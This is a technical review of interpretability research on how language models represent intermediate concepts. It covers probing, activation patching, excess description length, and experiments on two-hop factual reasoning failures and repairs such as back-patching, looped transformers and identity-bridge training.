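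The reverse mismatch also occurred in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the text–image direction had a strong and specific effect on a spatial task, but a probe along this direction distinguished navigation from logic only 54% of the time, while probes along random directions averaged 82.5%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also describe what looks like an unused concept. In Emu3, another model trained on images and text, a probe identified the endpoint with 90.4% accuracy, but the model answered only 12–18% of the same questions correctly. They conclude that the model has the information and fails to use it. This is less certain because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so part of the shortfall may come from answers in an unusable form. Also, in every model except Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, the endpoint was most readable at the embedding layer, before any computation on the question, so the probe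 may have picked up a cue in the wording instead of an endpoint the model had computed.

### Combining the results

A combination of tests can often identify the kind of gap, though no single test can. Probing several layers with several wordings can distinguish a concept that is absent, appears too late or varies with the wording from one that is present but unused. If the concept is readable early enough but has no effect, patching in a working copy from another question can help explain why. If the patch corrects the answer, the later layers can use the concept, but not in the form the model originally computed. If the patch makes no difference, the later layers do not look up the answer from that position.

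The table uses invented numbers to show how this might look in a hypothetical 40-layer model that looks up birthdays between layers 20 and 28. The model always answers both sub-questions correctly, and there are ten possible friends, so a probe would be right 10% of the time by chance. The last column shows the effect, on questions the model got wrong, of replacing the activation at "friend" in layer 18 with the activation at "Ben" from "When is Ben's birthday?", or the equivalent for other people. Using activations from unrelated questions instead corrects at most 4% of the answers.

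| Kind of gap | Composite failure rate | Probe accuracy, layer 18 | Probe accuracy, layer 32 | Answers corrected by patching at layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 88% | 11% | 12% | 81% |
| Too late | 85% | 13% | 94% | 79% |
| Inconsistent across contexts | wording A: 9%; wording B: 84% | A: 93%; B: 14% | A: 95%; B: 15% | B: 80% |
| Unused, because of its form | 86% | 92% | 93% | 78% |
| Unused, because no lookup follows | 87% | 92% | 94% | 6% |

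## Telling a missing concept from a latent one

A model that fails to identify Ben while working out the birthday of Ann's friend may still name him when asked directly who Ann's friend is. In that case the concept is latent, meaning the model can represent it but doesn't use it for the task. If the model can't identify Ben in any context, the concept is missing.

The remedy depends on whether the concept is missing or latent. A latent concept only has to be connected to the task, and the connection is much the same for every person, so training on a few people's friends may correct the answers about everyone else's. A missing concept has to be learned, so the training data must contain the information that defines it. Practice on two-hop questions about other people can't teach a model who Ann's friend is. Reinforcement learning can't either if the gap makes every answer wrong, because there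 are no correct answers to reward. A developer who mistakes a missing concept for a latent one will use too little data or the wrong data. The opposite mistake wastes effort, and the unnecessary training may damage other representations.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

The most direct test compares what a probe can read with what the model answers. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the concept may be latent. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for analogies in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In one task, the model had to rank short stories by how closely their underlying structure matched that of a given story, where true matches illustrated the same proverb. In the other, the model received a phrase from one of Augustine's Latin sermons and had to find others in the same sermon that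 paralleled it in form and meaning, as "life might die" parallels "health might be wounded".

The score was mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate. On the sermons, probes scored 0.93, while the models scored 0.17–0.18 when prompted. On the stories, probes and prompted models both scored about 0.35. Taken at face value, these results suggest the models had a latent concept of rhetorical parallels but little concept of narrative analogy.

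Neither conclusion is safe, because the probes may have picked up only where each phrase stood in the text. Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98, better than any probe on the activations alone. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this cue, so the prompted models could not have used it. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, which the prompted models did not.

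The low scores on the stories are consistent with a missing concept, but the probes used a single list of numbers for each story, which may have lost the structure of the plot. Some language models can do the task, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82 when prompted. Probing a frozen network makes it hard to tell whether a concept is missing or latent, so researchers have also studied what changes when they train the network further.

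### The case that fine-tuning reuses what is there

Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly puts existing abilities to use. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a network's underlying capabilities. The network usually learned a "wrapper", a minimal transformation on top of a capability that made it seem to have changed. For example, a model that has learned to stop giving birthdays might still look up the right date and then suppress it. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the networks again on a task for which the hidden capability was useful, the networks began using it after only a few training steps.

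*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, which a model needs in order to say what is in the red box after reading that the coin is in the red box and the key is in the blue one. Models get much better at this after fine-tuning on mathematics. The study found that largely the same circuit, meaning the set of components that together do the task, was responsible before and after fine-tuning. In each model, the circuit tracked the position of the right entity. The components of the original circuit, taken from the fine-tuned models, even did better than the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from handling position information better. The intermediate concept, the position of the entity, was therefore already present before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it more useful.

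*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. A hundred weights can hardly store a new skill, so much of the ability on these tasks must already have been present in the pretrained model.

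Studies from 2026 looked more closely at how supervised fine-tuning changes the inside of a network. In this training, a model learns from prompts paired with the desired responses. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published models with 1 to 32 billion weights before and after this training. One measure compares the geometry of two sets of representations and equals 1 if they match. In the largest model, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The attention weights also changed most near the output.

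This pattern fits the surface alignment hypothesis, the idea that supervised fine-tuning brings out abilities from pretraining and mainly changes how the model expresses them. However, Zhao and colleagues then trained only the middle layers using LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains small matrices added to them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.5%, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to all layers. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers gave worse results. So the layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning are not the ones where change helps most, and small changes in the middle of a network may matter a good deal.

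In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that the apparent stability also depends on the measure. He fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on four tasks and compared activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity of the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above in all three layers he examined. He then used a sparse autoencoder to convert the same activations into features. For the model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity at layer 22 of 26 fell to 0.557. Some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task.

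If the new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old ones, their component perpendicular to the old ones is still 28% of their total length, because 0.96² + 0.28² = 1. A new concept might need only one perpendicular direction.

The drop to 0.557 doesn't show that new concepts formed, either. Features in this autoencoder switch on only above a threshold, so small shifts in the activations can turn many of them on or off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the model before fine-tuning, so it could describe the new activations only in terms of the old concepts. A concept created by fine-tuning might end up in the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out.

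### Why this may not hold in general

These studies show that fine-tuning often reuses existing mechanisms, but most of them used tasks that the starting model could already partly do. Researchers can compare an entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning only if the original model has one. Chopra started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so much of what fine-tuning usually changes may have changed before his first measurement. These results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that the starting model fails because it lacks a necessary concept.

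The amount of training also matters. Chopra used 2,000 examples for three of his tasks and 50 for the fourth. A model that learns a task from so few examples probably had most of what it needed, and a model that lacked a concept might not have acquired it from them. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the usual counterargument to the reuse view is that post-training teaches specific skills, as the very large fine-tuning datasets of earlier open models suggest. The essay favours the view that post-training mainly draws out existing abilities, but it rejects the idea that only style changes, because models also score higher on difficult reasoning tests. Higher scores alone don't show which view is right, because a model could improve by learning something new or by making better use of what it had.

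Average similarity is also a coarse way to look for a single concept. Zhao and colleagues averaged over whole texts and many inputs. If fine-tuning taught a model to identify Ben at the word "friend", the representation would change at one position in a small share of the texts, and the average would barely change. A better way to distinguish learning from reuse would be to measure how much information the model had to take from the training data.

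### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (January 2026). They distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one. A model may fail equally badly in both cases before fine-tuning and do equally well afterwards, but teaching should require it to absorb much more information.

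The measure treats loss as the length of a message. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 4 bits for 1/16. It is also the shortest average message that would convey the answer to someone with a copy of the same model. Suppose that a sender has a list of questions and answers, and a receiver has only the questions. The sender transmits the first answer, both train their copies of the model on it, the sender transmits the second answer, and so on. The messages get shorter as the model improves. Their total length is the prequential minimum description length:

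MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. The excess description length is

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

where L_test is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The term n · L_test is what it would cost to transmit n new answers using the finished model. The difference between the two costs is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples. On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, EDL is the area between the curve and the final test loss. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, and EDL is close to zero.

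When training elicits a latent capability, Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the model learns what to do from the first few examples and gains little from the rest. When training teaches a new capability, EDL per example may rise at first, because each example supplies a part of the capability and the model can't predict new answers well until it has most of the parts.

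They illustrate teaching with a model based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. A task has K separate concepts, and each training example involves one of them at random. The model knows a concept once it has seen an example of it, and until then its loss on that concept is higher by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is approximately

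EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

Suppose a model has to learn one friend for each of 100 people, from 16 candidates. Then K is 100, and Δ is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Assume the model predicts a friend perfectly once it has seen the answer. Because some people come up more than once, 100 examples cover about 63 people, and transmitting the answers takes about 253 bits. The trained model still has to guess for the other 37, so its average test loss is about 1.47 bits, or 147 bits for 100 new questions. EDL is 253 − 147 = 106 bits, or 1.06 bits per example.

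For comparison, suppose another model already represents all the friendships but has not learned how to interpret the question. It assigns equal probability to 16 readings, each of which would lead to a different answer. The first answer takes 4 bits to encode and identifies the correct reading, so later answers take no bits. EDL is then 4 bits, however many examples follow.

| Training examples | People seen so far | EDL per example, friendships unknown | EDL per example, friendships known |
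|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.19 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 50 | 39% | 0.72 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 1.06 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 179 | 83% | 1.19 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 300 | 95% | 1.07 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.40 bits | 0.004 bits |

The total approaches 400 bits for the model that has to learn the friendships, 100 times as much as for the model that already knows them. Testing a single dataset size could mislead, though, because with 10 examples, EDL per example is higher for the model that already knows the friendships. A researcher who tried only datasets of 200 examples or more would see EDL per example fall for both models and miss the rise that indicates teaching.

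In real fine-tuning, a model also learns the format of the answers, for example that each one starts with "The answer is". It learns this quickly, so EDL per example may fall at first even when the model still has to learn the capability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training settings (a low learning rate keeps the early losses high), so comparisons need the same settings throughout. Real concepts also often share structure, unlike the friendships in the toy model, where knowing one doesn't help with the next.

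A companion paper from 2026, *Bits That Count*, tested the predictions in language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model a capability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. In their preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues report the two predicted patterns for several model families with 1 to 14 billion weights. EDL was also close to zero when they shuffled the labels.

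The most convincing experiment taught the model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with an operator. This turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Without this experiment, differences in task difficulty alone might have explained the two patterns.

EDL's main limitation for studying the repair of an intermediate concept is that it measures prediction, not representations, as Donoway and colleagues stress. A model that memorised the answers to a thousand two-hop questions would have to absorb a lot of information without ever identifying a friend. A missing concept could also take few bits to learn if the network already had everything needed to build it. A low EDL shows that the improvement required little information, but one still has to examine the original model's activations to find out whether the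 concept was already there.

### Concepts that return after deletion

Another approach is to remove a concept from a network and see how quickly it comes back. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried this with small language models that they had fine-tuned to mark the names of people, places and organisations. To remove the concept of a location name, they ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the original task.

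In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, this pruning lowered the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. (F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of names found, and 1 is perfect.) Retraining raised the score to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight. The concept had partly moved to earlier layers. Many of the neurons that came to represent it had responded to similar concepts before the pruning and continued to do so. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept.

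The control experiment is less clear. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the supposed concept neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking therefore does not seem to have found the neurons that mattered most, at least in this model. F1 also recovered more slowly after random pruning, which Lo and colleagues take as a sign that quick relearning is specific to concept neurons. But the random pruning did more damage, so a slower recovery is unsurprising. Two epochs after the concept pruning, F1 was 0.454, higher than before pruning, which suggests that the model had not finished learning the task when the experiment began.

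The DistilBERT result is weak evidence about concepts that never formed. Half of the neurons survived the pruning, including some that responded to related concepts. Other copies of the concept itself may also have survived, like those Jiang found after deleting a probe's direction. The surviving parts of the later layers had already learned to use information about locations. Retraining could build on all of this, whereas a network that has never had the concept may lack the features needed to build it and later layers that would use it.

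Quick recovery is therefore better evidence of how much survived the deletion than of how hard the concept is to learn. The same applies to the parity networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned and retrained.

A fairer test would compare two networks of the same design. One would train on data that include the concept and then lose it through pruning, while the other would train on data with the concept removed. Both would then get the same fine-tuning examples. If the network trained without the concept needed no more examples than the pruned one, quick recovery after pruning would be a reasonable guide to repairing missing concepts. The multiplication experiment comes closest to this test, although it involved no pruning. In that experiment, the model without the earlier teaching needed far more information.

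## A worked case: two-hop questions in language models

Researchers have diagnosed why language models can get two-hop questions wrong and have developed several repairs. The diagnosis began in 2024 with pretrained language models, but the successful repairs were in small transformers that researchers trained on controlled sets of facts in 2025 and 2026.

### A bridge entity that arrives too late

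Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", because a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" can do so without identifying Lennon. They then compared the queries the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

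Patchscopes, the method used to read the activations, inserts an activation into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. If the description names John Lennon, the activation counts as encoding him. At the word "Imagine" and the equivalent words in other queries, the bridge entity was readable in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer appeared at the last word of the query, in middle to upper layers. This suggests that the early layers identify Lennon, the middle layers pass the result to the end of the query, and the later layers retrieve his spouse.

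In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The evidence that lateness causes the failures is weaker in the other models. The delay was 2.1 layers in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, 1.3 in Pythia 12B and only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared at a slightly earlier layer when the model failed.

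Biran and colleagues also ran a more direct test, called back-patching. They recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same query again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The activation then passes through the layers in between a second time. Suppose a model identifies Ben at layer 12 but stores birthdays in layers 6 to 10. If the activation from layer 12 is moved back to layer 5, those layers can then use it. Back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position.

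That share is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve in practice. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a query counted as rescued if any pair worked, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair to use. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching at the last word of the query rescued more answers than back-patching at the source entity. Many of the failures may therefore lie in the second step, and a late bridge entity may be only part of the problem.

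### Whether the hops follow the layers in order

The account so far assumes that a model works through the hops in order, from lower layers to higher ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues dispute this for longer chains. That January, they applied Patchscopes to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and to Llama 3 8B, using two- to four-hop questions about real facts, and looked at those the models answered correctly.

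Two-hop questions followed the expected order. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject of the question, and the answer first appeared at layer 10.1, at the last word. In four-hop questions, however, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The effect was weaker in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions still appeared after the first bridge entity, at layer 9.5 rather than 5.4.

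Their explanation is that early layers recall many associated facts at once, using all the words read so far, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. The words "Ann", "friend" and "birthday" might together make 3 May more likely before the model has identified Ben. This early effect may have little influence on the final answer. In Llama 3, corrupting early activations at the last few words of a question did much less harm than corrupting the subject. It did more harm in GPT-J, the weaker model.

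These findings do not contradict the order for two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues saw no inversion. For longer chains, they make it risky to assume that each bridge entity has its own layer and that a repair only has to move the entity to an earlier one.

### A transformer trained on invented facts

It is hard to know which facts appeared together in a pretrained model's training text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) by training a transformer from scratch on data from an invented world. Their study offers the fullest explanation of why the second step fails.

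The world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen entity, so there are 40,000 facts. A fact consists of three symbols, equivalent to "Ann, friend, Ben". A two-hop question also consists of three symbols, equivalent to "Ann, friend, birthday", and the model has to supply the fourth.

The researchers divided the 40,000 facts into two groups. In training, 38,000 facts, here called "practised", appeared on their own and could also appear as steps in two-hop questions. The other 2,000, here called "isolated", appeared only on their own. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions made from practised facts, or 7.2 questions for every practised fact. According to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, models learn to answer new two-hop questions only when this ratio exceeds about 5.4.

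The transformer in this case had 8 layers and 768 activations per position. It was trained for 3.5 million steps, then tested on two-hop questions that were not in the training data.

| First fact (Ann's friend) | Second fact (Ben's birthday) | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

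The model had learned the isolated facts and could state them when asked directly. It could also use an isolated fact as the first step in answering a two-hop question, but not as the second.

The model first memorised the training questions. Much later, it began to answer new questions that combined two practised facts, and later still, questions with an isolated first fact. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact stayed near zero to the end of training, so more training on the same data evidently did not fix this failure.

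### One representation of Ben

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find the bridge entity, Ben. By layer 5, Ben had a high probability at the position of "friend". From layer 6 on, at the position of "birthday", the answer became more probable and the word "birthday" less so. They therefore took the layer 5 activation at "friend" as the representation of the bridge entity. At an early checkpoint, after 3,000 steps, the answer became probable without any clear sign of Ben, which suggests that the model had memorised whole questions.

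A model that identifies Ben should represent him in much the same way whether he comes up as Ann's friend or as Carl's brother. The researchers tested this with activation patching. In a two-hop question from the training data, such as the birthday of Ann's friend, they replaced the layer-5 activation at "friend" with one from another fact that leads to Ben, such as "Carl, brother". They then checked whether the model still gave Ben's birthday.

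Early in training, the replacement usually led to a wrong answer. The model's representation of Ben still depended on how the question had introduced him. The first section called this kind of gap inconsistent across contexts. Replacements from practised facts then succeeded more often, and accuracy on new questions made from practised facts rose at the same time. Replacements from isolated facts improved later, together with accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact.

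The curves rise together, but this alone does not prove that consistent representations cause the improvement. Two controls make a causal link more plausible. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using it. In case the model had already stored the answer at the second relation, the researchers also replaced the activation there with one from a question with a different answer. The model could then get the right answer only by combining the second relation with the inserted representation of Ben.

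### Upper layers that only output entities

By the end of training, the model identifies Ben by layer 5 and represents him consistently, but it still can't give his birthday if that fact is isolated. Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts.

Given the input "Ben, birthday", the model's lower layers look up the answer, which is present at the position of "birthday" by layer 5. Layers 6 to 8 only have to turn this representation into an output. In the two-hop question, the representation of Ben is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the birthday. Training taught them to do this for facts that appeared as second steps in the two-hop training questions. For an isolated fact, the lower layers always supplied the answer during training.

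Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the last layer's. For single facts, the map from layer 5 predicted the final activations almost perfectly, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was clearly worse, so the upper layers were doing something more complicated.

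The other experiment blocked attention between positions in three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference to single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers had the opposite effect. The model therefore needs information about the bridge entity in the upper layers to answer two-hop questions, but it doesn't need to attend to the subject again in those layers to recall single facts.

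This links two of the four kinds of gap. The failure can be described as Ben's representation appearing too late, after the layers that can look up the isolated fact have run, or as the representation being present but unused, because the layers that receive it have not learned that fact. A repair can therefore either make the representation available to the earlier layers, as back-patching does, or train the fact into the layers where the representation appears.

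### Retraining the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues first brought the facts to the upper layers. They started from the finished model and repeated the following procedure over several rounds:

1. Train the whole model on its original data for a while, so that it doesn't lose what it has learned.
2. Run it on the two-hop training questions and store the layer-5 activations for each entity as a bridge and for each relation as a second step.
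3. For each isolated fact, such as Ben's birthday, combine the stored activation for Ben with the stored activation for "birthday".
4. Feed this pair into layer 6 and train layers 6 to 8 to output the right answer.

The model's accuracy on two-hop questions containing an isolated fact rose substantially from almost zero, although its training included no such questions. The researchers plot the improvement as a curve but don't state the final accuracy, so the size of the improvement is less certain than for the other repairs.

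The result is good evidence for the diagnosis. If the model had been unable to represent Ben, or its upper layers unable to look anything up, training those layers on single facts in this form should not have helped with two-hop questions.

The training covered all 2,000 isolated facts, and the test questions used those same facts. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can copy known facts into the upper layers, but not that the upper layers learned to look up facts left out of the retraining. That difference would determine whether the method is practical for a language model with millions of facts.

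The procedure also depends on the earlier training having succeeded. The stored activations are useful only if the model represents Ben in the same way across questions, and Zhang and colleagues waited until it did. A model still at the memorising stage would have no stable representation of Ben on which to train the upper layers.

### Running the same layers twice

Their other repair was a looped architecture, in which layers 5 to 8 have the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so the model in effect runs one block of four layers twice. The model can then look up any fact in layers 5 to 8 that it can look up in layers 1 to 4, provided that it represents Ben similarly at the start of both passes.

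Looped training produced that similarity. The cosine similarity between Ben as the bridge entity at layer 5 and Ben as an ordinary input symbol at layer 1 was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. For the second relation, the values were 0.31 and 0.85.

Accuracy rose from almost zero to 97% on questions with only the second fact isolated, and to 84% on questions with both facts isolated. An appendix to the same paper gives the looped model's accuracy with both facts isolated as 60%, so the improvement is clear but its exact size is uncertain. Depth also mattered, since a four-layer looped model, which runs through two layers twice, reached only around 10% when both facts were isolated.

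Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without shared weights. After each pass through the training data, they fed the input symbols of all single facts directly into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to answer. This raised accuracy with an isolated second fact to nearly 100%, but lowered accuracy with an isolated first fact from over 80% to around 6%. With both facts isolated, accuracy reached only 4%.

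They suspected that training the upper layers on the same facts in two forms caused the interference. To test this, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts and dropped those facts from the ordinary training data. Accuracy recovered to 25% with an isolated first fact and 15% with both isolated. This supports their suspicion, though most of the damage remained.

The looped architecture also worked on natural-language facts about people from Wikidata. A GPT-style model scored 79% and a Llama-style model 74% when the second fact was isolated, and 66% and 62% when both facts were. These were again newly trained models. The researchers chose a densely connected part of Wikidata so that they could again train on 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for an existing collection of two-hop questions from Wikipedia, well below the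 level at which models learn to answer new questions.

### The identity bridge

A looped model has to treat Ben in much the same way whether Ben is an output or an input. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to achieve this through the training data alone. Their models learned facts such as "Ann, friend → Ben" and "Ben, birthday → 3 May", usually with no two-hop questions.

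These data don't require the model to connect the two appearances of Ben. It has to output "Ben" in one fact and process "Ben" as input in the other, and it can learn to do these with unrelated features. The researchers checked this by taking the activation at "friend" in "Ann, friend" and inserting it in place of "Ben" in "Ben, birthday". A GPT-2-style model completely failed to produce the right date.

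The identity bridge adds one training example per bridge entity, with the same entity as input and output, such as "Ben → Ben". In the simplest version of the task, which has one relation for the first step, models then went from failing two-hop questions to answering nearly 100% correctly. Small LLaMA-style, Qwen3-style and Gemma-style transformers did equally well.

To find out how such a small change could have this effect, Lin and colleagues analysed a model without attention. Each symbol in the question contributes a row of scores, one for each possible answer. The model adds up the rows and picks the answer with the highest total. The scores below are adapted from an example in their proof to use Ann and Ben, and omit terms that become negligible when there are many people.

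| Input | Ben | 3 May | Other people | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| friend | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| birthday | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Ann + friend** | **1.5** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Ben + birthday** | 1 | **2** | −1 | 1 |
| **Ann + friend + birthday** | 0.5 | **1** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two totals are for training examples, and the model gets both right. The third is for the two-hop question, which the model has never seen. 3 May scores highest here too, because Ann contributes 0.5 to it, even though no training example connects Ann to that date.

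This score is a by-product of gradient descent. Among the solutions that fit the data, training tends towards those with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the score table. Rows that are multiples of each other keep this sum low. In the example, Ben's row needs a high score for Ben to fit the identity example and a high score for 3 May to fit his birthday. Ann's row needs only the score for Ben, but because the whole row is half of Ben's, it also has half his score for 3 May.

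Without the identity example, training doesn't require a high score for Ben in Ben's row, so the two rows have nothing in common. One solution gives Ann a score of 1 for Ben, gives Ben a score of 1 for 3 May, and sets everything else to about 0. This model would answer "Ben" when asked for the birthday of Ann's friend. Lin and colleagues proved that, under a technical assumption, training with the identity examples leads to the right answer for every such two-hop question when there are many people, while training without them always leads to a wrong answer.

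### A right answer without the intermediate concept

In this simplified model, the identity bridge repairs the answer without supplying the intermediate concept. The model goes directly from Ann to 3 May and never identifies Ben. Lin and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, and they found similar patterns of scores in a GPT-2-style transformer.

The shortcut works less well when the first step can involve several relations. If Ann has a friend and a teacher, her row points to both birthdays. In a model that only adds scores, the word "friend" adds the same amount to 3 May whoever the question is about, so the model can't reliably select the right date for each person. Accuracy fell steadily in both the simplified model and the transformers as the number of relations rose from one to nine.

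Much smaller starting weights, or stronger weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training), slowed this decline. Under these conditions, the hidden-layer representation of "Ann, friend" also moved closer to that of "Ben". This looks more like a real intermediate concept, but the evidence is a two-dimensional picture of the activations for a few examples.

The benefit also seems specific to each entity. When Lin and colleagues kept identity examples for only some bridge entities, two-hop accuracy closely matched the share they kept. Learning "Ben → Ben" evidently did little for questions whose bridge entity was someone else. For three-hop questions, even the simplified model needed two-hop examples in addition to single facts and identity examples.

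Pretrained language models can already repeat a name, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this gives them a form of identity bridge. They fine-tuned several such models on single facts. When a model began to answer a two-hop question correctly, it also tended to give the right answer a higher probability after a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one about the city where "the novel" was born. This is consistent with a direct association between subject and answer, but it doesn't show that the ability to repeat names produced that association.

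### Attempts on pretrained models

If being able to repeat a name were enough, pretrained models should be able to combine newly learned facts without special help. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, found that they could not. (The authors later renamed the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.)

The researchers invented 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the fine-tuning data included both single facts and the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions. They paraphrased each question 30 times to help the models learn the facts and not just the wording. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

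The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the spouse's name before answering. When they had to answer immediately, accuracy was no better than chance. Loss can show partial progress that accuracy misses. In the two models for which the researchers could measure it, the loss on the right answers was nearly the same as on answers taken at random from other questions, which showed practically no such progress.

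Both facts in each test question were isolated, and the standard transformer in the study by Zhang and colleagues also scored almost zero in that case. The fine-tuned models also had much less practice. Their data contained one two-hop question for every two practised facts, not counting paraphrases, compared with 7.2 per practised fact in the invented world.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of forcing the missing step in Llama 3 8B. First, they fine-tuned the model in stages and limited which layers could change, so that the facts for the first step would be in earlier layers than those for the second. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering two-hop questions with written reasoning.

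In their second attempt, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its hidden activations. This also failed to produce two-hop answers without written reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis may explain this. A later layer may store Ben's birthday and receive a representation of Ben, but it may be unable to use that representation to retrieve the birthday if it learned the fact from text containing the name "Ben". In Zhang and colleagues' successful retraining, the upper layers learned each fact from the same kind of activation that represents the bridge entity in a two-hop question. Nobody has tested this explanation on Balesni and colleagues' models, and the small number of two-hop examples may have been the larger obstacle.

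The same models did better when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model can then learn to predict the city directly from the first person. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of direct association, so here too a higher score would not prove that the model identifies the spouse.

### Repairing a trained model or starting again

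The repairs differ in whether they can help someone who already has a trained model.

| Method | Change to the model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-patching | None; activations moved while a trained model runs | 0% (failed queries only) | 32–66%, if one knew the best layers |
| Retraining the upper layers | New weights in a trained model | Almost 0% | Substantially higher (no figure stated) |
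| Looped architecture | New training run | Almost 0% | 97% with an isolated second fact; 60% or 84% with both isolated |
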